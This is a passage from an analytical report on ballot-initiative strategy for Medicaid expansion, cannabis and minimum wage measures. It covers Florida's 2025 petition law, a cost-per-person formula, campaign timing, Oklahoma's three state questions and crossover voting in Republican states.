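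Expansion in Wyoming would benefit few people. The state's health department expected roughly 19,000 to enroll within two years, so a sponsor would need about two valid signatures for every person covered. *Closing Medicaid Coverage Gap Would Provide Over 1.5 Million Uninsured Adults Path*, from CBPP, a research group that favors expansion, put only about 6,000 Wyoming residents in the coverage gap itself. Even if a measure passed, it might not produce coverage, because voters cannot force the legislature to pay the state's share.

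Wyoming's advocates have therefore concentrated on lawmakers. The state House passed an expansion bill in 2021, but a Senate committee defeated it. In 2022 another committee approved a bill after a Republican legislator from Montana described his state's experience. Steve Harshman, a Wyoming Republican, said he had voted against expansion "probably 10 times" and had changed his mind. Wyoming still has not expanded Medicaid.

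### Florida

Florida has by far the most people who would gain coverage among the states where a Medicaid initiative remains possible. But an initiative there needs 60% of the vote, a threshold voters adopted in 2006, and the legislature has changed the petition law four times since 2019.

Florida officials cleared the Medicaid measure for signature gathering in December 2018, according to Ballotpedia's *Florida Medicaid Expansion Initiative (2028)*. Its local committee, Florida Decides Healthcare, soon put the effort on hold because of changes to the petition rules and the coronavirus pandemic, as McCarthy (2024) reported. The Fairness Project had given the committee more than $400,000 in legal services, printing and other help. It made its last contribution in October 2020 and then paused its support.

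Hannah Ledford, the Fairness Project's campaigns director, told KFF Health News that the group would return once there was a "really strong, viable ballot measure campaign." She said it was not built for efforts lasting many years. The local committee wanted to build support gradually through grassroots partners across the state, and Holly Bullard, one of its leaders, acknowledged that the Fairness Project did not work that way.

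In 2022 the committee's campaign manager, Jake Flaherty, estimated that reaching the ballot would cost at least $10 million and persuading voters another $10 million. The first figure assumed that circulators would earn $20 an hour, because Florida bans payment per signature. The committee had about $250,000. In February 2024 it set out to raise $12 million for a 2026 petition, as Becker's reported in *12M Medicaid expansion campaign launches in Florida*. Flaherty was encouraged by the cannabis and abortion measures then heading for the 2024 ballot, and he said the committee's own polling showed strong support.

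Both of those measures won majorities but missed 60%. The next spring, as WLRN recounted in *Coalition working on Medicaid expansion in Florida grows by two* (2026), legislators passed House Bill 1205, a top priority of Governor Ron DeSantis. DeSantis said the petition system was open to fraud and that wealthy interests were using it to buy changes to the constitution. He signed the bill on May 2, 2025, when several committees were already collecting signatures.

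The law barred people who live outside Florida, noncitizens and most people with felony convictions from collecting petitions. A sponsor that knowingly uses an ineligible collector faces a $50,000 fine for each one. Volunteers who hold more than 25 signed forms from people outside their families must register with the state and complete training. Sponsors have ten days, down from 30, to deliver a form after a voter signs it, and are fined $50 for each day a form is late. Voters must also write a state identification number or part of their Social Security number on the form.

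County supervisors could now charge the full cost of checking signatures, including mailing a notice to each voter whose form they verify. The parties to a later lawsuit agreed that this raised the estimated cost of verifying a statewide petition from $1.131 million to $4.381 million. The increase alone would take up more than a quarter of the budget of a committee that had hoped to raise $12 million.

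Florida Decides Healthcare's circulators found voters more reluctant to sign once the form asked for identification numbers. Its petition vendor, which had employed noncitizens and people from other states, stopped work in late August or early September 2025. The vendor's employees later testified that the financial risk had deterred it from working on any Florida initiatives. On September 25 the committee gave up on the 2026 ballot. It had collected hundreds of thousands of signatures, but officials had validated only 72,917 of the 880,062 it needed.

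The committee and other sponsors had sued, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech. Judge Mark Walker blocked the ban on nonresident circulators in the summer of 2025, but an appeals panel let the state enforce it again on September 9. Smart & Safe Florida had rehired 45 nonresidents in the meantime, and officials later discarded the 28,000 petitions those circulators had collected.

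After a two-week trial, Walker upheld the challenged rules that he had the power to review. He wrote that the initiative process was "virtually dead" except for controversial issues that could attract tens of millions of dollars, according to News From The States' *Federal judge upholds Florida's citizen initiative restrictions* (2026). He also said he would have found the bans on nonresidents and noncitizens unconstitutional if he had been free to follow his own analysis. Florida Decides Healthcare (2026) argued on appeal that he should have done so, because the panel's earlier decision was preliminary and did not bind him. Florida filed its response on October 13, 2026, according to Democracy Docket.

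No Medicaid measure appeared on Florida's ballot that November (Pedersen, 2026, *Medicaid Expansion*). The committee is now trying to qualify for 2028 without petition circulators. Voters request a form online, and the committee mails it with a prepaid return envelope. More than 100 grassroots groups are sharing the link, Becker's reported in *Florida Medicaid expansion campaign sets sights on 2028 ballot*. The American Heart Association and the political arm of the American Cancer Society joined the effort in February 2026.

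The 2028 requirement is based on the same 2024 turnout, so the committee again needs about 880,000 valid signatures. If officials reject a third of its forms, it must collect nearly 13,000 a week for two years. Smart & Safe Florida collected forms at six times that rate in 2025, but it had 1,300 paid circulators. Florida Decides Healthcare chose a mail drive partly to avoid fines for late delivery. But Smart & Safe Florida told the court that the ten-day limit effectively rules out using the mail, since a sponsor can owe a fine when a voter signs a form and forgets to mail it.

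### Expected cost per person helped

A simple formula can combine most of these tests:

Expected cost per person helped = (Q + q × C + p × D) ÷ (p × s × N)

- Q is the qualification cost, which includes drafting, legal review, signature gathering and verification fees.
- q is the chance that the measure qualifies for the ballot.
- C is the cost of the campaign from qualification to election day.
- p is the chance that the measure both qualifies and wins. It equals q multiplied by the chance of winning once on the ballot.
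- D is the cost of defending the law after it passes, in court and against repeal.
- s is the chance that a law that has passed survives and takes effect.
- N is the number of people the law would reach.

The numerator is the expected spending. The sponsor always pays for the petition, but pays for the campaign only if the measure qualifies for the ballot and for the measure's defense only if voters approve it. The denominator is the expected number of people helped.

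The table compares a small, cheap state with a large, expensive one. The large state's costs draw on Flaherty's estimates for Florida, with about $3 million added for the rise in verification fees. All the other inputs are illustrative. The last column uses the large state's figures but lowers the threshold for winning to a simple majority.

| Input | Small state | Large state, 60% to pass | Large state, simple majority |
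|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification cost (Q) | $1 million | $13 million | $13 million |
| Chance of qualifying (q) | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| Campaign cost (C) | $3 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of winning once on the ballot | 70% | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of qualifying and winning (p) | 59.5% | 12% | 32% |
| Defense cost (D) | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance the law survives (s) | 85% | 90% | 90% |
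| People reached (N) | 40,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Expected cost per person helped | $190 | $264 | $100 |

In the small state, the sponsor expects to spend $1 million on the petition, $2.55 million on the campaign and about $0.3 million on defense. It expects to help 20,230 people (59.5% of 85% of 40,000). The large state has 15 times as many people to help, but in this example its 60% threshold makes it the worse choice. With a simple majority rule, it would be much better than the small state.

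Wyoming differs from the small state in the table. Suppose the costs were the same, but the measure had a 30% chance of qualifying, a 40% chance of winning if it qualified, and a 50% chance of taking effect if it won, because initiatives there cannot force appropriations. If it reached 19,000 people, the expected cost would be about $1,700 per person.

The results depend heavily on guesses. Doubling the large state's chance of qualifying to 80% cuts its cost to $164 and reverses the ranking. Raising its qualification cost to $40 million, the amount Trulieve's chief executive gave for the 2024 cannabis petition, raises the figure to $681. A sponsor that cannot narrow these ranges shouldn't choose between two states based on a modest difference in the results.

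The formula also helps explain why the Fairness Project waited in Florida. A sponsor that joins after other donors have paid for the petition and the measure has qualified pays only for the campaign and defense. With the large state's 60% threshold, its expected cost falls from $264 to $64 per person. Waiting makes sense for each donor individually, but the petition goes unfunded if they all wait.

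### What the formula leaves out

An average does not show the risk of getting nothing. The large state with the 60% threshold has an 88% chance of ending without a new law. Its expected spending of $17 million would cover four of the small campaigns, which would have a 97% chance of at least one win if their results were independent. A sponsor with risk-averse donors might reasonably prefer the four small campaigns, even at the same cost per person. For Medicaid, however, no such group of small, cheap states remains.

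The formula also credits the sponsor with everyone the law reaches, including people who would have gained coverage anyway. If Wyoming's legislature were likely to expand Medicaid within a few years, an initiative would mainly give people coverage a few years sooner. Conversely, if a petition pushed legislators into acting and the sponsor withdrew it before the vote, the formula would count it as a failure.

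In practice, local groups are already active in some of the states that sponsors consider. Missouri's wage campaigners approached the Fairness Project for help in 2017, and Florida Decides Healthcare kept going after its national backer paused. A local group that has already recruited volunteers raises the chance of qualifying, but its willingness to lead may matter more than any number in the table. Jan Cartwright of Healthy Wyoming, an advocacy group, said a ballot campaign there was "not for the faint of heart." A national sponsor would have trouble running one without enthusiasm from local advocates like her.

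Donors have their own preferences about where to campaign. A hospital association will pay for an expansion campaign in the state where its members operate but has little reason to fund a cheaper one elsewhere. Patient groups can be more flexible, though they may also keep supporting a campaign in a difficult state. In 2022, after Florida changed its petition rules, Lucy Dagneau of the American Cancer Society's political arm called the state "an even higher hill to climb." The organization still joined the 2028 campaign there, after the state had added more restrictions.

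Hall has also argued that each new expansion state makes it harder for Republicans in Congress to cut Medicaid. "Expanding Medicaid anywhere protects it everywhere," she has said. If she is right, a small state is a more valuable target than its enrollment alone would make it, because it has as many senators as a large one. Any such effect is hard to measure, and it did not stop Congress from cutting Medicaid in 2025, although Congress kept the 90% federal match for the expansion group.

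Campaigns can help or hurt later ones. Florida Decides Healthcare learned from the 2024 cannabis and abortion petitions, according to News From The States' *On heels of cannabis, abortion-rights initiatives, a group wants to expand Medicaid*. But the strong though losing votes for those two measures prompted the 2025 petition law. Florida Decides Healthcare had no measure on the 2024 ballot, yet it faced the law's higher fees and lost its chance to get on the 2026 ballot.

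## Ordering and timing the campaigns

Once a sponsor has a list of workable states, it has to choose which to enter first and which election to aim for, though it often has limited control over either. Local groups may start a petition before any national organization takes an interest, and in some states the governor sets the date of the vote.

### Medicaid, 2017–2022

The Medicaid ballot program's first vote was in Maine. Governor Paul LePage had vetoed five expansion bills, and in November 2017 voters approved expansion with 59%, as Zahn recounts in *Mainers voted to expand Medicaid last year* (2018). Four more states voted in 2018, according to Ballotpedia's *Healthcare on the ballot*, and only Montana's measure failed.

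| Date | State | Yes vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Maine | 59% | Passed |
| November 2018 | Idaho | 61% | Passed |
| November 2018 | Nebraska | 54% | Passed |
| November 2018 | Utah | 53% | Passed |
| November 2018 | Montana | 47% | Failed |
| June 2020 | Oklahoma | 50.5% | Passed |
| August 2020 | Missouri | 53% | Passed |
| November 2022 | South Dakota | 56% | Passed |

Maine's result led directly to Nebraska's campaign. Supporters had brought an expansion bill to Nebraska's legislature every year since 2013. Molly McCleery of Nebraska Appleseed, a local advocacy group, recalled that the bills got "progressively less attention and less support." On the night Maine voted, state senator Adam Morfeld tweeted that he would propose putting expansion on Nebraska's ballot. He then contacted people from the Maine campaign and began working with the Fairness Project, Nebraska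 Appleseed and Families USA, a national health care group. This account comes from *Understanding Power-Building Ecosystems*, a collection of case studies of ballot campaigns.

Morfeld's proposal went to a legislative committee, and supporters began a petition in March 2018. They had until July 5 to collect about 85,000 valid signatures and meet separate thresholds in 38 of Nebraska's 93 counties. Voters approved the measure a year after Maine's vote.

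Idaho and Utah differ because their campaigns began before Maine voted. Axios' *Why there won't be a wave of Medicaid ballot initiatives*, published the week of Maine's vote, reported that supporters in both states were already collecting signatures. In Idaho, Luke Mayville of the local group Reclaim Idaho spent the summer of 2017 driving a 1977 motorhome around the state to gauge support. Utah's advocates also started on their own, then attracted the Fairness Project, which by April 2018 had supplied more than 90% of their roughly $900,000.

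Maine's example was not enough by itself to bring expansion to a vote in Missouri, which Axios named alongside Nebraska as a possible next state. Gary Peterson, who led a small petition effort there, could not win over the state Democratic Party and suspended the effort in February 2018, according to Zahn. Missouri did not vote on expansion until 2020, after a much broader coalition had formed.

### Cannabis, 1996–2024

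California and Arizona approved medical cannabis measures in 1996. Alaska, Nevada, Oregon and Washington followed in 1998, Maine in 1999 and Colorado in 2000. Washington's voters had rejected a broader drug initiative in 1997, with 40% in favor. Later medical campaigns lost in South Dakota in 2006, Arkansas in 2012 and Florida in 2014, where the measure received 58% of the vote but needed 60%. All three states eventually approved medical cannabis, and Nebraska did so in 2024 with 71%. Ballotpedia's *History of marijuana ballot measures and laws* is the main source for these results and the table below.

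Most states legalized medical cannabis before adult use. The Network for Public Health Law attributes this partly to the different values people attach to the two uses. It adds that starting with medical cannabis lets a state refine its regulations before opening a larger market.

Adult-use campaigns lost repeatedly before their first wins in 2012.

| Year | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | None | Alaska 2004 (44%), Colorado 2006 (41%), Nevada 2006 (44%), California 2010 (47%) |
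| 2012 | Colorado (55%), Washington (56%) | Oregon (47%) |
| 2014–2015 | Alaska (53%), Oregon (56%) | Ohio (36%) |
| 2016 | California (57%), Maine (50.3%), Massachusetts (54%), Nevada (54%) | Arizona (49%) |
| 2018 | Michigan (56%) | North Dakota (41%) |
| 2020 | Arizona (60%), Montana (57%), New Jersey (67%), South Dakota (54%) | None |
| 2022 | Maryland (67%), Missouri (53%) | Arkansas (44%), North Dakota (45%), South Dakota (47%) |
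| 2023 | Ohio (57%) | Oklahoma (38%) |
| 2024 | None | Florida (56%, needed 60%), North Dakota (47%), South Dakota (44%) |

The New Jersey and Maryland legislatures referred their measures to voters. South Dakota's supreme court later struck down that state's 2020 measure. Washington, D.C., also approved adult-use cannabis in 2014.

After California voters rejected legalization in 2010, many reformers planned to try again there in the 2016 presidential election. Steinmetz (2014) reported that they also expected that year's votes in smaller states to influence the California contest. Presidential elections bring out more young people, who were friendlier to legalization, but they have given adult-use measures a modest advantage at best. Since 2012, states have approved 10 of 15 such measures in presidential years and five of nine in midterms. *The Grassroots of Grass*, the study of 32 cannabis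 initiatives, also found no significant association between turnout and passage.

### The minimum wage, 1996–2026

Minimum wage measures have passed about as reliably as Medicaid expansion measures, and over a much longer period. Voters approved 28 of 32 between 1996 and 2024, including 24 in a row from 1998 to 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *Results for minimum wage and labor-related ballot measures, 2024*.

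| Year | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | California (61%), Oregon (57%) | Missouri (29%), Montana (44%) |
| 1998–2004 | Washington 1998 (66%), Oregon 2002 (51%), Florida 2004 (71%), Nevada 2004 (68%) | None |
| 2006 | Arizona (65%), Colorado (53%), Missouri (76%), Montana (73%), Nevada (69%), Ohio (57%) | None |
| 2013–2014 | New Jersey 2013 (61%), Alaska (69%), Arkansas (66%), Nebraska (59%), South Dakota (55%) | None |
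| 2016 | Arizona (58%), Colorado (55%), Maine (56%), Washington (57%) | None |
| 2018 | Arkansas (68%), Missouri (62%) | None |
| 2020–2022 | Florida 2020 (61%), Nebraska 2022 (59%), Nevada 2022 (55%) | None |
| 2024 | Alaska (58%), Missouri (58%) | California (49%), Massachusetts (36%) |
| June 2026 | None | Oklahoma (45%) |

The list leaves out campaigns that succeeded without a public vote. In Massachusetts, for example, a 2018 signature drive led the legislature to adopt a $15 minimum wage, according to The Fairness Project's *Our Campaigns*.

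The Pew Research Center described 2004 as the turning point because Florida and Nevada voted for higher wages and for President George W. Bush on the same day. Six states voted on the minimum wage in 2006. The timing of these measures also follows federal policy. Congress left the national minimum at $5.15 from 1997 until 2007, then raised it in three steps to $7.25 in 2009. No state voted on an increase between 2006 and 2013. The measures returned after the federal rate had again gone several years without a rise.

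The two minimum wage measures defeated in 2024 were unusual. California's minimum was already $16, the second-highest of any state, and its measure would have raised it to $18, the highest wage ever proposed on a statewide ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California, Massachusetts become first states to reject minimum wage increase ballot measures* (2024). It lost by less than two points. The Massachusetts measure applied only to tipped workers, whose employers would have had to pay them the full state minimum. Oklahoma's defeat can't be explained the same way, because its measure would have raised the minimum from $7.25 to $15.

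### Three explanations of the order

The order and timing of the campaigns fit several explanations of why the programs spread as they did. Campaigners may have learned from each win how to run the next campaign, and each win may have reassured voters in other states. Sponsors may instead have started with the easiest states, which would make later defeats likely even if the campaigns were just as good. Or national opinion may have been moving toward the policy anyway, and each state voted yes once enough of its own residents supported it.

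There is good evidence that campaigners, at least, learned from earlier campaigns. Morfeld's calls to Maine are one example. A 2015 investigation by News21, a student reporting project, describes another, involving the Marijuana Policy Project. Adult-use campaigns before 2012 had mostly argued that prohibition fed a black market and that a legal market would raise tax revenue. The group's polls then showed that people were more likely to support legalization if they thought cannabis was less harmful than alcohol. Colorado's campaign argued in 2012 that it was, and won. The Marijuana Policy Project then used the same approach in other states, and the lawyer who had written Colorado's initiative helped draft Maine's, with a lower tax to suit voters there.

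David Cooper of the Economic Policy Institute told Fortune (2014) that minimum wage advocates were also using ballot measures "because it's been successful."

There is much less evidence that a win in one state persuades voters in another. North Dakota and South Dakota both border Montana, which legalized adult-use cannabis in 2020, and Minnesota, which did so in 2023, yet support for legalization moved in opposite directions. It rose from 41% in 2018 to 47% in 2024 in North Dakota and fell from 54% in 2020 to 44% in 2024 in South Dakota. If voters were learning from their neighbors, support should have moved in the same direction in both states, so local events or differences between the measures must have mattered more.

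Sponsors openly say they look for states they can win. In 2017 Jonathan Schleifer, then the Fairness Project's executive director, told Axios that Texas and Florida were poor candidates for a Medicaid initiative, despite the number of people who would gain coverage. Katherine Howitt of Community Catalyst, a health advocacy group, pointed out that ballot campaigns are politically risky. A defeat can give legislators a reason to reject the same policy, so sponsors have good cause to start where they expect to win.

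The Marijuana Policy Project made similar judgments. In 2015 its executive director, Rob Kampia, called campaigns in Michigan, Missouri and Ohio "outlier initiatives" that were less likely to pass, and he thought Ohio's was premature. Ohio voters rejected the measure that fall, but all three states legalized adult use by popular vote between 2018 and 2023.

Cannabis results fit the easiest-first explanation well. Since 2010, eight of ten adult-use measures have passed in states that had voted Democratic in the three previous presidential elections, compared with only four of 13 in states that had voted Republican in all three. (The Democratic figure includes Oregon's 2012 defeat, which Ballotpedia leaves out of its partisan tally.) Republican-voting states held five of the 18 votes between 2010 and 2020, but eight of the ten from 2022 to 2024. The later defeats therefore reflect where the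 votes took place more than a national turn against cannabis.

The order of the Medicaid campaigns fits this pattern less well. Idaho and Utah are among the most Republican states in the country, yet they voted in the program's second year because local people had already begun organizing. The average yes vote was about 57% in the four wins of 2017 and 2018, compared with 53% in the three later wins. Including Montana lowers the earlier average to 55%. With so few ballot measures, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

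The idea that campaigns start in the easiest states does not fit the minimum wage votes. Missouri and Montana were among the first states to vote, and both rejected their measures in 1996, then approved new ones in 2006 with more than 70% of the vote. Differences between the proposals help explain the change in Missouri. The 1996 measure would have set a minimum of $6.75 and raised it by 15 cents every year, while the 2006 measure set it at $6.50, which was worth much less after a decade of inflation.

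Rising public support explains much of how cannabis measures fared before 2020. *Timeline of cannabis laws in the United States*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, collects national polls that put support for legalization at 25% in 1995, 36% in 2005, 48% in 2012 and 68% in 2020. Colorado's yes vote rose by 14 points between 2006 and 2012, close to the 12-point national rise over roughly the same period. The new argument about alcohol can therefore explain little of Colorado's gain, unless support there rose more slowly than in the country as a whole.

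National support for legalizing cannabis rose by only three points between 2012 and 2014, too little to explain the rise in Oregon's vote from 47% to 56%. The 2014 Oregon measure also had a different text and a well-funded campaign. After 2020, national support stayed between 68% and 70%, so it cannot explain South Dakota's decline either.

Support for wage measures did not rise overall between 2006 and 2024. The average yes vote was 65% in 2006, 62% in 2014, 57% in 2016 and 65% in the two measures of 2018. The five measures that passed from 2020 to 2024 received between 55% and 61%. Sponsors proposed higher minimum wages over this period, from about $6.50 in 2006 to $15 in the 2020s, so voters could have grown more sympathetic to the policy even as the vote for each new proposal shrank.

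Political scientists have run into the same difficulty in studying policy diffusion, the spread of laws between states. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry, 1990) found that a state was more likely to create a lottery when its neighbors had one, but that its own finances and politics also mattered. *The Social Contagion Model* (Julianna Pacheco, 2012) found that anti-smoking laws in neighboring states increased public support for such laws at home. Ballot sponsors hope for that kind of persuasion, although the Dakotas' cannabis votes show no sign of it.

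Craig Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter showed mathematically in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008) that governments learning only from their own experience can adopt policies in much the same pattern as governments learning from each other. A run of similar laws is therefore weak evidence that states learned from each other. Ballot programs make the pattern even harder to interpret, because a single national sponsor may be choosing the states and paying for several campaigns at once.

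Better evidence would start with the dates when organizing began. Idaho's campaign was under way months before Maine voted, although the election dates alone suggest that Idaho followed Maine. A sponsor's private polls would also help. If the sponsor ranked the states before its first campaign and then worked down the list, that would support the easiest-first explanation. To test whether voters learn from other states, researchers would need to ask the same question every year in many states and see whether support rises faster in places near a state that has just changed its law.

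Any such study would also have to include campaigns that lost or never reached the ballot. Sponsors' records are unreliable for identifying these. For example, the Fairness Project's campaigns page lists all seven of its Medicaid victories but omits Montana.

### Three votes in Oklahoma

Oklahoma is an unusually useful case for studying election timing. Its voters decided one measure on each of the three policies within six years, and Governor Kevin Stitt set all three dates. None fell on a November general election.

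| | Medicaid expansion (State Question 802) | Adult-use cannabis (State Question 820) | $15 minimum wage (State Question 832) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 30, 2020 | March 7, 2023 | June 16, 2026 |
| Type of election | Primary | Special election | Primary |
| Yes votes | 340,572 | 217,078 | 281,171 |
| No votes | 334,019 | 349,284 | 348,914 |
| Yes share | 50.5% | 38.3% | 44.6% |
| Margin | Won by 6,553 | Lost by 132,206 | Lost by 67,743 |
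| Turnout of registered voters | A little over a third | 25% | 26% |
| Counties in favor, out of 77 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The Medicaid count is from Ballotpedia's *Oklahoma State Question 802, Medicaid Expansion Initiative (June 2020)*, and the turnout figure for that vote is an early estimate from Sapulpa Times' *State Question 802 barely passes; Creek County June election results* (2020). The wage count and turnout are from OICA, a child advocacy group.

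The no vote was nearly the same each time, between 334,000 and 349,000, while the yes vote varied by more than 120,000. A fairly constant group of opponents may vote in every election, with the result depending on how many supporters turn out. But we can't tell from the totals whether the same people voted no each time. Some Oklahomans who voted for Medicaid expansion may have voted against the other two measures.

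**Medicaid, June 2020.** In April 2020, Stitt put the Medicaid question on the June primary ballot (Associated Press, 2020). Advocates worried that a summer primary during the pandemic would keep their supporters at home, according to KFF Health News' *COVID Pandemic Jeopardizes Vote On Oklahoma Medicaid Expansion*. But the pandemic may have helped them, because it led to record absentee voting. Preliminary figures in ThinkAdvisor's *Oklahoma Voters May Have Added Medicaid Expansion to State Constitution* (2020) show that 80% of absentee voters supported expansion, compared with 45% of those who voted in person on election day.

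More than half of the mail ballots came from registered Democrats, according to Oklahoma Watch's *After Oklahomans Vote, Four Takeaways From The Primary* (2020). Many of these voters would presumably have voted in person in a normal year, so mail voting did not necessarily create the majority. But the measure won so narrowly that it would have failed if about 9% of its absentee supporters had not voted.

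Oklahoma organizers wanted their cannabis question on the November 2022 ballot. They missed it after a slow signature check, and the state supreme court ruled that too little time was left for legal challenges. NonDoc's *SQ 820, recreational marijuana initiative petition* reports that the question would then have gone to voters in 2024, but Stitt, who opposed the measure, called a special election for March 2023. Oklahomans already had local elections scheduled for that February and April. Nichanian's *Oklahomans Reject Recreational Weed in Low-Turnout Election* (2023) quotes Andy Moore, who runs a group that promotes voting, as saying the date was "clearly a way to suppress turnout."

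The comparison with Oklahoma's medical cannabis vote in June 2018 appears to support him. The yes vote fell 57%, from about 508,000 in 2018 to 217,000 in 2023, while the no vote fell only 9%. But the 2018 question proposed a more popular policy, and many people had since come to dislike the result. Oklahoma had 2,759 medical dispensaries by the 2023 vote. Pat McFerron, who managed the opposition campaign, interpreted the defeat as a reaction to how far the medical system had gone.

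County results suggest that many voters changed sides. Oklahoma, Tulsa and Cleveland counties had each backed medical cannabis with more than 62% of the vote, but all three voted against adult use. According to The Frontier (2023), no votes rose from 2018 in 16 counties even though far fewer people voted. Low turnout alone cannot explain that increase. Opponents won despite raising far less money than supporters, about $280,000 compared with $5 million.

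Supporters of Oklahoma's minimum wage measure submitted nearly 180,000 signatures in July 2024, almost twice the number they needed. ABC News' *Oklahoma governor delays vote on minimum wage hike until 2026* reported that the state election board did not receive Governor Stitt's proclamation in time for that November's ballot. Stitt then chose the June 2026 primary, saying that a separate election would cost taxpayers about $1.8 million. He had accepted the expense of a separate election to hold the cannabis vote early, and his office did not answer a question about why he treated the two measures differently.

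Amber England, who led the wage campaign, told Tulsa Flyer (2026) that officials chose June "because they knew turnout would be low." The primary also gave independents little reason to vote. Oklahoma had nearly 500,000 registered independents, and they could vote only on the wage question that day, according to an Oklahoma Policy Institute news roundup (2026).

Jonathan Small, president of the conservative think tank Oklahoma Council of Public Affairs, rejected this explanation in *Don't blame the calendar for SQ 832's defeat* (2026). He noted that more people voted on the wage question than in the June primaries of 2022 or 2024, and that medical cannabis and Medicaid had both won in June. He attributed the defeat to worries about inflation, automatic annual increases and the loss of exemptions for teenagers and farm jobs. His examples show that a measure can pass in June, but they do not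 address England's complaint that November would have brought out a larger and different electorate.

Turnout in November 2022 was 50%, according to News 9's *Significant Decrease In Voter Turnout For SQ820* (2023). As a rough calculation, if half of Oklahoma's 2.42 million registered voters had answered the wage question, about 580,000 more people would have taken part than in June. If the June voters had voted the same way, the measure would have needed support from about 56% of the additional voters to pass. The equivalent figure for the cannabis measure is about 62%.

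The wage figure is plausible, since similar measures won 58% in Missouri and 59% in Nebraska, two other Republican states, in November elections. The cannabis figure is much less plausible, because no adult-use measure in a state with a Republican voting history has received more than 57%. Oklahoma's wage campaign may therefore have lost because of the election date, but the date probably did not decide the cannabis vote.

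Sponsors elsewhere face the same risk. In May 2020 Missouri's governor, Mike Parson, put Medicaid expansion on the August primary ballot, saying the decision was "about policy, not politics" (Missouri governor's office, *Governor Parson Signs Proclamation Placing Medicaid Expansion on August Primary Ballot*, 2020). The measure still won. Where an opponent can choose the date, a sponsor should poll both likely primary and likely November voters before paying for a petition.

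## Winning voters across party lines

Voters in Idaho, Utah and South Dakota approved Medicaid expansion, though Democrats seldom win statewide elections there. The expansion is part of the Affordable Care Act, which Republican candidates spent years promising to repeal. Minimum wage measures have won even larger shares of the vote in some Republican states.

### How far the measures ran ahead of Democrats

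The table compares each measure's yes vote with a Democratic nominee's vote share. The nominee is the one for president in presidential years and for governor in midterm years, or for senator where the state did not elect a governor. Maine, Oklahoma and Missouri voted on Medicaid outside a general election, so their rows use the Democratic share in the nearest presidential election. The gaps are differences between the rounded shares.

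| Measure | Yes vote | Democratic candidate | Candidate's share | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid, Maine, 2017 | 59% | Hillary Clinton, president, 2016 | 48% | 11 |
| Medicaid, Idaho, 2018 | 61% | Paulette Jordan, governor | 38% | 23 |
| Medicaid, Nebraska, 2018 | 54% | Bob Krist, governor | 41% | 13 |
| Medicaid, Utah, 2018 | 53% | Jenny Wilson, senator | 31% | 22 |
| Medicaid, Oklahoma, June 2020 | 50.5% | Joe Biden, president | 32% | 18.5 |
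| Medicaid, Missouri, August 2020 | 53% | Joe Biden, president | 41% | 12 |
| Medicaid, South Dakota, 2022 | 56% | Jamie Smith, governor | 35% | 21 |
| Wage, Arizona, 2016 | 58% | Hillary Clinton, president | 45% | 13 |
| Wage, Arkansas, 2018 | 68% | Jared Henderson, governor | 32% | 36 |
| Wage, Missouri, 2018 | 62% | Claire McCaskill, senator | 46% | 16 |
| Wage, Florida, 2020 | 61% | Joe Biden, president | 48% | 13 |
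| Wage, Nebraska, 2022 | 59% | Carol Blood, governor | 36% | 23 |
| Wage, Alaska, 2024 | 58% | Kamala Harris, president | 41% | 17 |
| Wage, Missouri, 2024 | 58% | Kamala Harris, president | 40% | 18 |

On average, the Medicaid measures ran 17 points ahead of the Democrats, and the wage measures ran 19 points ahead. De la Fuente and Bhandari (2018) found a similar gap in an overlapping set of elections in *Popular, but not Pivotal*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way. Wage measures in ten states between 2013 and 2016 averaged 60% of the vote, while Democrats running for the highest offices on the same ballots averaged 43%.

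In Idaho the gap sets a minimum on how many people crossed party lines. Even if everyone who voted for Jordan also voted for Medicaid expansion, they would account for only 38 of the measure's 61 points. The other 23 would have come from the 62% of voters who chose someone else for governor, so at least 37% of those voters supported expansion. The share is higher if some of Jordan's supporters voted no.

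That reasoning works only when the same people vote in both contests. Oklahoma's measure received 340,572 yes votes in June 2020, and Biden received about 504,000 there in November, so Democrats alone could in principle have supplied every yes vote. The Maine and Missouri votes on Medicaid have the same problem. The best evidence of crossover on Medicaid therefore comes from Idaho, Nebraska, Utah and South Dakota, which voted on it in ordinary November elections.

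A large gap can also reflect a weak candidate. The Democrats' vote shares in the Medicaid rows range from 31% to 48%, while the measures' shares range only from 50.5% to 61%. The gap also doesn't show that a campaign persuaded anyone. A poll in summer 2018 found that 70% of Idahoans wanted to expand Medicaid to close the coverage gap, nine points more than the measure received in November. The campaign may have done more to keep existing support than to win new support.

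### City votes and rural votes

Most of the Medicaid measures relied on large majorities in cities, but in Idaho and South Dakota expansion also carried most counties. Mayville, who co-founded Reclaim Idaho, collected the county counts for most of these states in a 2020 article for *Commonweal*. The South Dakota count comes from *Amendment D* (2022), a post on the liberal blog Dakota Free Press written when one county was still too close to call.

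| State | Counties in favor | Share of counties |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 35 of 44 | 80% |
| South Dakota | 37 of 66 | 56% |
| Utah | 9 of 29 | 31% |
| Oklahoma | 7 of 77 | 9% |
| Montana (measure failed) | 5 of 56 | 9% |
| Nebraska | 8 of 93 | 9% |
| Missouri | 8 of 114 | 7% |

In Missouri, Medicaid expansion lost by an average of two to one in rural counties. But more than 200,000 rural Missourians voted for it, and a statewide measure needs votes even from counties it has no chance of winning.

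Clinton won 8.7% of the vote in Idaho's Bear Lake County in 2016, and two years later a majority there voted to expand Medicaid. County totals usually can't show how individuals voted, but if the electorate was similar, about 45% of the other voters must have supported expansion even if every Clinton supporter did. Mayville worries about places without this crossover support. He argues that progressive economic policies won't last if they depend on cities alone, because the Senate and many legislative districts give rural voters extra weight.

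### Taking the party labels off

Jonathan Schleifer, who led the Fairness Project during most of its Medicaid campaigns, explained its approach in Blue Tent's *Jonathan Schleifer on Winning on Healthcare and Wages with Ballots Initiatives*. He said Republicans had demonized the Affordable Care Act but not health care itself. His campaigns asked voters whether they wanted coverage for the cashier at their grocery store, or for a niece who worked two jobs and still couldn't afford it. Both of these people have jobs, which helps answer the objection that Medicaid discourages work.

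His successor, Kelly Hall, similarly said on the Daily Kos podcast *The Downballot* that a Republican can vote for a ballot measure without setting aside their party identity, whereas voting for a Democrat would require doing so.

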